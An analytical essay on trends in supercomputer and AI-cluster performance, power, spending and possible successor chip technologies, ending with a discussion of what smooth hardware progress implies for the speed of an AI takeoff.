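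### Power, budgets and missing machines

The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the slowdown to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling, which left chips limited by heat. This explains the slowdown in the 500th-fastest machine better than the one in the record speed, which kept accelerating for another five years. Treating speed as the product of power use and energy efficiency helps explain the delay.

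| Record holder | Power (megawatts) | Billion FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, 2006 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | 17.8 | 1.9 |
| LineShine, 2026 | 42.2 | 52 |

From 2006 to 2013, energy efficiency grew by about 41% a year and power use by 47%. From 2013 to 2026, efficiency grew by 29% a year and power use by only 7%. In logarithms, slower growth in power use accounts for nearly four fifths of the slowdown in the record. BlueGene/L used unusually little power, so the 47% figure probably overstates the earlier growth. Even so, laboratories seem to have kept the record on trend for several years by building machines that used far more electricity, and then largely stopped increasing it. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, LineShine's electricity would cost about $30 million a year.

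Purchase budgets have grown slowly too. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* puts the 1977 Cray-1A at $36.8 million in 2023 dollars and the 2008 Roadrunner at $140 million. Reed and colleagues give roughly $600 million for each of the first three US exascale machines. IBM abandoned its design for the Blue Waters supercomputer in Illinois because it would have cost $1.5 billion, and the centre bought a $188 million Cray machine instead.

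Owners are also keeping old machines for longer. At 27 new systems every six months, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low turnover to AI data centres, which are absorbing new hardware.

Some of the apparent slowdown may come from machines that their owners never submitted. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) notes that China was known to have several exascale-class systems but no longer took part. LineShine has since put China back at the top of the list, but no other large Chinese machine has followed, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts only 18 Chinese systems against 163 American ones. When an owner later submits a machine that had been kept off the list, several years of progress can appear on a single date.

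### How far ahead the record breakers were

Japan's Earth Simulator, a machine for climate and earthquake research, caused alarm in Washington in 2002 because it was five times as fast as the previous record holder, IBM's ASCI White. The record had been growing at a logarithmic rate of 0.60 a year, and ASCI White had set its mark a year earlier, so the Earth Simulator was

$$\frac{\ln(35.9/7.2)}{0.60} - 1 \approx 1.7 \text{ years}$$

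ahead of trend. The table repeats the calculation for other machines that won by a wide margin, using the record's average growth from 1993 up to the previous record.

| Machine | Speed (petaflop/s) | Times faster than previous record | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red (US), 1997 | 0.0011 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Earth Simulator (Japan), 2002 | 0.036 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| K computer (Japan), 2011 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
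| Sunway TaihuLight (China), 2016 | 93 | 2.7 | −1.5 (late) |
| Fugaku (Japan), 2020 | 416 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

None comes near the ten-year threshold for a moderate jump. Fugaku's lead rises to about three years if the baseline is the slower growth from 2013 to 2019.

The Earth Simulator had fewer processors than ASCI White, 5,120 against 8,192, but each of them had 5.3 times the peak speed of an ASCI White processor. The Earth Simulator also ran at 88% of its peak, compared with 59% for ASCI White. Its processors worked on long lists of numbers at once and had very fast memory, which made them expensive. Reed and colleagues estimated that the project cost about $500 million, including the building. ASCI White cost roughly $110 million, so the Earth Simulator was five times as fast for about 4.5 times the money. Computing per dollar had improved by about a tenth in a year, and nearly all of the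 increase in speed came from the larger budget.

### Jumps that money can buy

A buyer with ten times the budget can get about ten times as many chips and, if the network is fast enough, nearly ten times the speed. Price-performance hardly changes, because cost rises along with speed, and it may even get worse if a huge order drives up prices. Total speed can therefore jump without any advance in technology, but a jump in price-performance requires better technology or a seller willing to accept less money. Intel accepted less for Argonne National Laboratory's Aurora when it wrote off $300 million of a $500 million contract after long delays. That left Aurora at about $100 per trillion FLOP/s, roughly half El Capitan's price for the same speed.

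From the Cray-1A to El Capitan, peak speed rose about 18-billion-fold while the price rose 16-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 12% of the growth and better price-performance for the rest.

A much larger jump is now affordable. At the record's pace since 2013, ten years of progress is a 25-fold increase in speed. A machine 25 times as fast as El Capitan would cost about $15 billion at the same price per FLOP/s and draw about 740 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the AI data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. A company could therefore have bought a moderate jump in the TOP500 record for less than half the cost of that site, provided manufacturers could supply more than a million suitable chips. No one has done so, presumably because few buyers need that much 64-bit arithmetic.

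### AI training clusters

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They estimate that these make up 10–20% of the world total by performance. The growth rates below are for systems that ranked among the ten fastest when they opened.

| Measure | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16 bits | 2.5 |
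| Number of chips | 1.6 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 |
| Power | 2.0 |

Dividing growth in speed by growth in cost shows that price-performance improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. Higher spending therefore accounted for about 70% of the growth in speed, compared with 12% for traditional supercomputers.

Pilz and colleagues contrast the 2.5-fold yearly growth of AI clusters with 45% a year for the fastest TOP500 machine between 1994 and 2023. The 45% figure looks too low for the whole period, because the record has grown by an average of 70% a year over the long run, but it is close to the pace since 2013. AI clusters have grown much faster than either rate. Companies' leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year, and those of governments and universities grew 1.9-fold.

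AI companies rarely submit their clusters to the TOP500, so the list no longer shows how fast the largest supercomputers are. Microsoft did submit Eagle, which has 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips and scored 561 petaflop/s, or 39 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, soon had about 100,000 H100s. At Eagle's speed per chip, it would have scored 3.9 exaflop/s, 77% more than LineShine scored almost two years later. A cluster of that size would probably be less efficient than Eagle, but even at three fifths of Eagle's speed per chip it would be faster than LineShine.

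Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power has doubled every ten months, and lists Colossus 2 as the largest site in November 2026. These computing capacities can't be converted directly into Linpack scores, because many newer AI chips are poor at 64-bit arithmetic.

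Spending can speed up growth abruptly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity AI companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. At the later rate, sixfold growth would take about two years.

Spending can also slow the growth in speed. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends to 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that five of the largest cloud companies were about to invest more cash than their businesses generate, so further increases would depend on borrowing or other outside money. If spending on the largest cluster levelled off while price-performance kept improving at its recent pace, yearly growth in speed would fall from a factor of 2.5 to about 1.3.

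## Technologies that might replace today's chips

If spending on the largest AI clusters levels off, further growth in their speed will depend on better chips. Nearly all current chips use CMOS, the standard silicon transistor technology, and researchers are working on about ten possible successors. The effect of any successor on the price-performance trend depends on how much further CMOS can improve and on how much of a computer's cost comes from the parts the new device would replace.

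### How much more efficient silicon can become

Erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the factor of ln 2, but the slip is too small to affect their conclusions.)

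Nvidia's H100 uses 700 watts to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times the limit for one bit. Part of the gap exists because each operation involves many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs at least about 300 transistors, of which 30 switch in each operation. A 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 16 times as many. After allowing for this, the H100 still uses about 500,000 times the theoretical minimum.

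CMOS can't reach the Landauer limit of $k_B T \ln 2$, partly because switches have to be reliable. If the energy barrier in a switch were that low, heat would flip it about half the time. With a barrier of $40\,k_B T$, the chance falls to about 4 in 10¹⁸. Wires are a bigger problem. An H100 has perhaps 240 nanometres of wire to charge for each transistor that switches, and charging that much wire to 0.7 volts takes about 8,000 times the Landauer limit.

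Ho and colleagues combined plausible ranges for these quantities and found that the best possible CMOS chip would be about 207 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. GPU efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years, so a 207-fold gain would take 21 years, or until the early 2040s.

The estimate also depends on numerical precision. Ho and colleagues calculated the limit for 4-bit arithmetic and assumed that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. In real chips, speed has usually only doubled each time the number of bits halved. By that rule, an H100 that could do 4-bit arithmetic would be about 820 times below the limit.

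Other estimates leave less room for improvement. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the CMOS floor at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, only seven times better than the H100. That may be more accurate for an operation that includes fetching the data, but it can't be a floor for arithmetic alone, because Bill Dally's figure for a 16-bit addition is already 32 femtojoules. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) projected that chips would reach the Landauer limit within 15 to 60 years, but assumed that efficiency would double every 1.57 years. At the slower pace since 2000, the range becomes roughly 26 to 100 years.

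### Stacking transistors

CMOS circuits use two complementary types of transistor, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one type on the other. The Belgian research centre imec expects this design to become a candidate for production around 2033. The dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the density is calculated from the area of a basic circuit cell.

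| Generation | Expected year | Gate spacing × cell height (nanometres) | Density (current = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Current | 48 × 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 | 1.5 |
| A7, possibly with CFETs | 2033 | 42 × 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 | 3.2 |

In imec's plan, density would grow by about 10% a year and double every seven years, instead of every two under Moore's law. The plan shows no visible jump in density when stacking arrives.

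The expected dates for CFETs have also slipped. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes an earlier roadmap with CFETs in 2028, while LaPedus's *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs* gives 2031. According to TechInsights' *IBM’s NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET*, the French laboratory CEA-Leti first proposed the idea around 2006. If production starts in 2033, the technology will have taken about 27 years to get from proposal to production.

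IBM (2026) has shown a stacked research chip with nearly 100 billion transistors in an area the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of its 2021 chip. IBM also projects gains of up to 50% in speed or 70% in energy efficiency, but The Next Web (2026) points out that a single chip wouldn't achieve both at once.

Huawei has gone further towards production with LogicFolding, which divides a circuit between stacked layers. According to Huawei's results, reported by ZeR0 (2026) in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*, the method fits 55% more transistors into the same area without making them smaller and uses 41% less power at equal performance. Much of the benefit comes from shorter wires. Huawei argues that moving signals around a phone chip uses more power than switching its transistors, as Zhou (2026) explains in *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed*.

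But higher density doesn't necessarily make transistors cheaper. If LogicFolding needs two full layers of silicon to fit 55% more transistors into the same area, each transistor uses 29% more silicon than before. According to Huawei's own paper, the cost per transistor has stopped falling in the most advanced generations.

### New materials for the switch

In a very short silicon transistor, the control terminal, or gate, can't fully shut off the current. Two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulfide are only a few atoms thick, so the gate controls the whole channel and less current leaks. Researchers at Fudan University built a working 32-bit processor from 5,900 transistors made with such materials, according to Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025), but an H100 has about 14 million times as many transistors.

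Manufacturing has improved since then. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026) describes devices on standard 300-millimetre wafers, with gates about as closely spaced as in current silicon chips. It reports that 94% of the transistors worked, which is good for a research process. But if failures are independent, a circuit of 100 such transistors would have only a 0.2% chance of working. Half of all H100-sized chips would work without spare parts only if no more than about one transistor in 100 billion failed.

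Companies expect rapid progress on two-dimensional chips. Chuang (2026) reports a five-year target for mass production in *TSMC, ASML, and Imec target 2D chip mass production in Taiwan*. The Chinese start-up Yuanjiwei opened a pilot line in July and hopes to make chips equivalent to the 5-nanometre generation by 2029 (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*). By contrast, a roadmap published by Wccftech puts two-dimensional transistors at its end, in the 2040s. Both timelines could be right if the first products are simple circuits rather than advanced processors.

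Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, carry current with little resistance and could switch at lower voltages. In 2019, an MIT team built a processor with about 14,000 nanotube transistors. About a third of nanotubes grow as metals, which can't be switched off, and manufacturers would have to remove nearly all of these and line up the rest. *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), by the optical-computing company Lightmatter, argues that nanotubes could at most double efficiency, because wires use about half the energy. This limit is too low, since the energy used by wires falls with the square of the voltage. If nanotubes cut the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts, the wires would use about half as much energy, and the maximum gain would be nearly fourfold.

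Spin devices store a bit in the direction of a tiny magnet. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) cites experiments in which magnetic switches operated near the Landauer limit. But a magnet typically takes about a nanosecond to flip, while a signal in a 2 GHz processor passes through a dozen or more gates in half that time. The circuits that flip the magnet also use additional energy.

Superconducting logic carries current without resistance, and each switch can use as little as about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. But it has to be kept at around 4 kelvin, and removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes at least (300 − 4)/4 = 74 watts. Real refrigerators need several hundred. At 400 watts per watt of heat removed, each switch uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules in total, which is still less than the 10⁻¹⁶ or more that Ho and colleagues list for a CMOS gate. The bigger obstacles are that the switches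 are much larger than transistors and that nobody makes dense superconducting memory.

### Computing with light

Photonic chips multiply numbers by changing the brightness or phase of light and add the results at a detector. Sending signals as light avoids the energy needed to charge a wire. A grid with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs does $n^2$ multiplications but needs only about $2n$ conversions between electrical and optical signals. If each conversion uses one picojoule (an illustrative figure), the conversions use 0.25 picojoules per multiplication in an 8 × 8 grid and about 0.03 in a 64 × 64 grid.

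However, larger grids lose more light, so they need stronger lasers. The converters also use much more energy at high precision. In *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) model this energy as doubling with each extra bit, so an 8-bit converter would use 16 times as much as a 4-bit one.

Language models pose a further problem for some photonic designs, which work best when one of the two matrices being multiplied stays fixed. In the attention step, where a model relates each word to the others, both matrices change constantly. For one common design, an ordinary processor took about 1.5 milliseconds to calculate the settings for a 12 × 12 matrix, long enough for an H100 to do 1.5 trillion operations.

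| System | Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter processor, 2025 | 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second at about 80 watts | Company measurement |
| Crossbar design modelled by Zhu and colleagues | More energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200 | Simulation |
| Accelerator in *DxPTA* (2026) | 4.1 times a GPU's speed and 15.2 times less energy on an image model | Simulation |
| Q.ANT processor, 2026 | Runs a language model together with an AMD GPU | Demonstration without speed or energy figures |

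Simulated photonic chips are more efficient than GPUs, but the photonic processor that Lightmatter built is less efficient than the H100 GPU. It performs about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with the H100's 1.4 trillion, and is about a fifteenth as fast. It is still impressive because it ran several standard neural networks unmodified. Most of its parts are electronic, with 50 billion transistors and only a million photonic components.

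Other working systems are smaller or less general. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one with nine inputs and three outputs. The German company Q.ANT replaced a language model's attention layer with a Fourier transform, an operation that light performs naturally. Q.ANT plans commercial systems for the second half of 2027, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*.

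Photonics is more likely to be adopted first for communication between chips. Lightmatter itself now concentrates on optical links. Downing (2026) reports in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* that PsiQuantum, a quantum-computing company, is also developing optical switches for AI data centres. Its prototype has eight ports, while Google's mirror-based switches have 136.

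### Other ways of computing

**Analogue in-memory computing** avoids fetching weights by doing arithmetic where they are stored. Each memory cell's conductance represents a weight. A voltage applied to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. A 2023 IBM chip used 35 million such cells for speech recognition and achieved up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about nine times the H100's 16-bit figure but at much lower precision. Conductances drift over time and many cells wear out if rewritten too often, so the method suits running a fixed model better than training one.

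**Neuromorphic chips** imitate neurons by sending signals only when something changes. This saves energy when little is happening, such as when a camera is pointed at an empty room. It saves less on language models, which leave little of their arithmetic idle. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) notes that neuromorphic chips built in digital CMOS can't exceed the physical limits of CMOS devices.

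**Reversible computing** can in principle go below the Landauer limit because it doesn't erase information. Its circuits also recover most of the energy used to charge their wires. If charging takes time $t$ through a resistance $R$, the loss is roughly

$$E_{\text{lost}} \approx \frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2$$

Charging ten times more slowly therefore wastes a tenth as much energy, but the chip also does a tenth as much work in the same time. This usually costs more than it saves. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at $3,000. Ten chips running at a tenth of the speed would cost $300,000 and use $300 of electricity, so the same computing would cost nine times as much.

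**Probabilistic computers** use components that switch randomly with adjustable odds, so they don't have to generate random numbers digitally. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues more generally for using physical processes to compute instead of forcing components to behave like perfect digital switches. The hardware is best at drawing random samples, but most of the computing time in today's leading AI models is spent multiplying matrices, so developers would have to adopt different models to get the full benefit.

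**Quantum computers** can be exponentially faster at a few tasks, including factoring large numbers and simulating some molecules. The gain is smaller for many search problems, where searching $N$ possibilities takes about $\sqrt{N}$ steps instead of $N$. If an ordinary computer checks a trillion possibilities a second and a quantum computer takes a millisecond per step, the quantum computer is faster only for searches of more than 10¹⁸ possibilities. At that size, both take about 12 days. The main obstacle is errors. Google showed in late 2024 that spreading information over more physical qubits could reduce them, but each reliable qubit then needs many unreliable ones.

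### Why a cheaper part changes the total so little

A successor usually replaces only part of a computer. If that part accounts for a share $s$ of the total cost and becomes $g$ times cheaper for the same work, price-performance improves by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/g}$$

Amdahl's law applies to cost as well as time. If logic accounts for 40% of a system's cost, even free logic would improve price-performance by a factor of only 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

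| Share of cost replaced | Gain if the part is 10 times cheaper | Gain if the part is free | Free part, in years of progress at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 7.5 |

At the recent growth rate of 49% a year reported by Epoch AI, price-performance improves 54-fold in ten years. Making logic chips free would match that improvement only if they accounted for more than 98% of the total cost. At a slower growth rate of 15% a year, they would need to account for 75% of the total cost to match ten years of progress.

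The cost of memory alone currently rules out a gain of this size. TrendForce estimates that memory accounts for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. At that share, the same money would buy only 2.1 times as much computing even if everything else were free. At the 68% forecast for 2027, it would buy less than 1.5 times as much.

Most of the candidates are expected to save energy, which is a small share of the cost of computing. By Ho and colleagues' figures, free electricity would make an H100 only 9% cheaper to own and run, although lower power use would also save money on cooling and buildings. Electricity will become a larger share of the cost if chips keep getting cheaper faster than they become more efficient. At recent rates, it would cost as much as the hardware after about 16 years.

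Ho and colleagues' estimate also implies a limit on the price-performance of CMOS. If hardware were free and electricity prices stayed the same, the cost of computing on an H100 would fall 11-fold. A chip at the CMOS efficiency limit would cut the remaining cost by a factor of 207, for a total reduction of about 2,300-fold. At 49% a year, price-performance would take about 19 years to improve that much.

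The calculation may understate a successor's effect, because designers would change the rest of the system to suit it. If logic were free, for example, they could recalculate some results instead of storing them. If logic and memory each made up 40% of the cost, and free logic let designers halve the memory, price-performance would improve 2.5-fold instead of 1.67-fold, which is still far less than 54-fold.

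### What a level jump would require

To cause a level jump, a new technology would have to beat existing systems by a wide margin on a whole task, including memory and data movement. Manufacturers would also need to produce it in volume quickly, and customers would need to be able to run their existing software on it. Volume matters because buyers' average price-performance depends on what they can get. If a chip with 54 times the price-performance of existing chips accounts for 1% of spending, the average rises by 53%, roughly one year's normal progress. If it accounts for 10%, the average rises to 6.3 times its previous level.

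No candidate currently meets all three conditions. Stacked transistors are closest to mass production and can run existing software, but their gains are small. Photonic processors have run unmodified neural networks, though the best measured system is slower and less efficient than a GPU. Quantum computers could greatly improve performance in factoring or molecular simulation without making most other computing cheaper.

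The argument for a jump in price-performance is stronger than it was for earlier technologies because AI companies spend so much on one narrow kind of work, matrix arithmetic. A successor to today's chips would only have to do that well. A large buyer could also pay for a factory before the product became competitive on price, much as the US Army paid for ENIAC. If the first product of such a project were already far ahead of existing chips, the public would see an abrupt improvement.

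Gradual entry still seems much more likely. New technologies usually start in markets where their particular strengths matter, and optical links and simple two-dimensional circuits fit this pattern. Pricing would smooth the trend too. A company with a chip ten times cheaper to make could sell it for slightly less than competing chips and keep the difference as profit, so buyers would see little improvement until a rival offered a similarly cheap chip.

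### Whether AI-aided design shortens the delay

AI can already help engineers arrange circuits, simulate devices and search for new designs. Google has used a machine-learning system, AlphaChip, to lay out parts of several generations of its TPUs. Zhu and colleagues see a larger role for such tools in photonics, including inverse design, in which software finds a shape that produces a desired behaviour.

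Faster design doesn't speed up every stage of development. If a new technology takes 20 years to develop, and design and simulation take up 40% of that time (an illustrative share), making them ten times faster cuts the total to 12.8 years. Factories limit how quickly the rest can be done. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through a leading-edge factory, so 20 consecutive rounds of experiments take five years however quickly engineers analyse the results. AI could save more time if better simulations reduced the number of rounds or let researchers run more experiments in parallel.

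IBM began work on three-dimensional transistors in 2014 and demonstrated its stacked chip about 12 years later, but the chip still hasn't led to a commercial product. The demonstration came two years after IBM's first paper on the design, which suggests that development can sometimes go quickly. TechInsights contrasts those two years with the 20 years researchers have spent on CFETs.

AI may also help CMOS more than its rivals, at least initially, because silicon designers have decades of data, mature software and factories that can build AI-generated designs. If better design tools raised the growth rate of CMOS price-performance from 49% to 70% a year, a successor that took ten years to reach the market would need 3.7 times the price-performance it would have needed otherwise.

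## What smooth hardware trends imply about the speed of AI takeoff

No candidate to replace today's chips looks likely to make computing suddenly cheaper, and most earlier changes of technology didn't either. Some people take this as a reason to expect a gradual takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it). Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

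1. The price-performance of hardware has improved smoothly.
2. It will keep improving smoothly.
3. AI ability depends on effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.
4. Ability rises without jumps as effective compute grows.

There is a gap in this argument even if every premise is true. A company's effective compute is its spending, times the computing each dollar buys, times the efficiency of its algorithms. Logarithmic growth rates therefore add up:

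$$g_{\text{effective}} = g_{\text{price-performance}} + g_{\text{spending}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}$$

Smooth hardware progress makes only one of these terms smooth. Smooth growth can also be very fast, so the argument is weak evidence about how long a takeoff would last.

### How far the hardware premises hold

Since the 1950s, computing has had no well-established jump in price-performance equal to ten or more years of progress, though its rate of improvement has changed several times. But at 49% a year, Epoch AI's average for recent AI chips, a tenfold jump would equal only about six years of progress. It would fall below the ten-year threshold, yet be enormous for anyone training AI models. However, even the largest steps between generations of AI chips have been less than tenfold.

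The trend may not stay smooth, because prices depend on demand as well as technology, and AI companies now account for much of the demand. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that computing prices might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Memory prices and GPU rents rose in 2026, which fits this. Higher prices slow AI progress for a given budget, so they don't weaken the case for a gradual takeoff. But a glut of chips could cut prices several-fold within a year or two, which would speed AI progress up.

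### Spending and hardware overhang

Spending has grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78% of the growth in computation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, an increase of about 90-fold. Chips that improve by 49% a year would take 11 years to improve by the same factor.

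A company can also scale up training suddenly with hardware it already owns. If its largest training run uses a tenth of its computing power, the next run can be ten times larger without new chips.

This is a small example of a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power already large enough for much better AI once the algorithms exist. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argue in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that if missing algorithms delay human-level AI, hardware keeps improving in the meantime, so more of it is available when the algorithms arrive. With chips improving at 49% a year, the same money buys 7 times as much computing after a five-year delay. If total training computation grows fivefold a year, the factor is about 3,100. Smooth hardware progress can therefore make a takeoff more abrupt.

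Another overhang appears whenever a company finishes training a model. Training takes roughly $6ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Generating one token takes about $2N$ FLOP, so the same chips could generate about $3D$ tokens in the time that training took. A company that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens for 90 days could then use the same cluster to generate 7.7 million tokens a second, enough to run 770,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency the cluster could run 77,000 copies. If the model is the first that can do a researcher's job, the company gains a large research staff almost at once.

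The main reply to overhang arguments is that AI companies don't leave much hardware idle while they wait for the right algorithm. They run slightly worse models on it and keep testing new methods at a small scale, so a new model usually replaces one that was nearly as good. A large overhang would require a method that looks useless until someone tries it at full scale, or something that stops companies from scaling up, such as a rule. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies under a limit on pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) could spend the time finding better training methods. If the limit were later lifted, the companies could apply all of those methods at once.

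### What counts as algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the scaling of computation the key to AI progress, while accepting that algorithms and data matter. The premise about effective compute covers algorithms too, but this makes it partly circular. Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much more computation an older method would need to match a new model. By that definition, any improvement in ability counts as a rise in effective compute, whatever caused it. Ability then can't jump unless effective compute jumps, and the question becomes whether algorithms improve smoothly.

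There is some evidence that algorithms have improved at rates similar to hardware. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that in fields such as chess, factoring and logic problems, gains from algorithms were typically 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that this is because faster computers let people try more algorithms. If he is right, steady hardware progress helps keep algorithmic progress steady.

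Better training data has increased the efficiency of language models more than better algorithms in the narrow sense have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest budget, $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these gains come to 44-fold, or 88% a year, which is faster than chips have improved. This may be an underestimate, since some improvements help only in much larger models.

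### Arguments for continuity

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, a slightly worse one will already be transforming the economy. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would involve far faster economic growth than the world has had so far.

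His argument depends on competition, because many well-funded teams trying to improve something should already have found the easy large gains. The history of computing gives this some support. The largest jump in speed came with the first electronic machines, when few people were working on automatic computing and an army was willing to pay for a one-off machine. AI now attracts far more effort, so such jumps should be rarer.

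Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from the way innovations arrive. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argued that progress usually consists of many small improvements by different groups, so no single project is likely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. This is mainly a claim about who would benefit, rather than how fast growth would be. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated brains that doubles roughly every month.

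Yudkowsky's best-known counterexample is the human brain. It is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and similarly built, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, so small changes could produce large gains once that ability mattered, whereas AI companies are optimising directly for useful abilities. His reply is good for abilities that companies measure and sell, but weaker for abilities that nobody is tracking.

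Smooth improvement on individual steps can also look sudden on whole tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$.

| Success on each step | Success on a 200-step task | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | 34 steps |
| 99.5% | 37% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 82% | 693 steps |

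Steady exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete can look abrupt to someone who needs 200-step tasks, because AI goes from useless to fairly reliable at them. The main measure used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is task length, based on how long the task takes a person. Growth has sped up even on this measure, which smooths out such thresholds. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the estimated doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half, which raises annual growth from 3.3-fold to roughly 10-fold.

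### Researchers who no longer work at constant speed

Yudkowsky objects that Moore's law was smooth because it describes the work of human engineers, whose brains ran no faster in 2000 than in 1970. In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, he asked what would happen if AIs did the research, running on computers whose speed doubled every two years of work. The first doubling would take two years, the next would take one because the researchers would be thinking twice as fast, and the one after that would take six months. These times add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite.

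Each improvement in chips has been harder to find than the last, but the difficulty has grown slowly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in the effort behind chip density, which built up over some 25 doublings, so each doubling took only about 12% more effort than the last. If researchers' speed doubles each time while the task grows by 12%, each doubling takes 56% as long as the one before. With a first doubling of two years, the whole series takes 4.6 years, compared with 4 if the task did not grow.

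Physical delays are a more effective reply to Yudkowsky's series. If building and testing take up half of the first two years, and faster thinking doesn't shorten them, the doublings take 2 years, 1.56, 1.31 and so on, but never less than one year, so the growth rate can at most double. Denser chips also no longer bring a proportional gain in speed. If each doubling of density makes the researchers only 1.4 times as fast, the series takes ten years even without physical delays.

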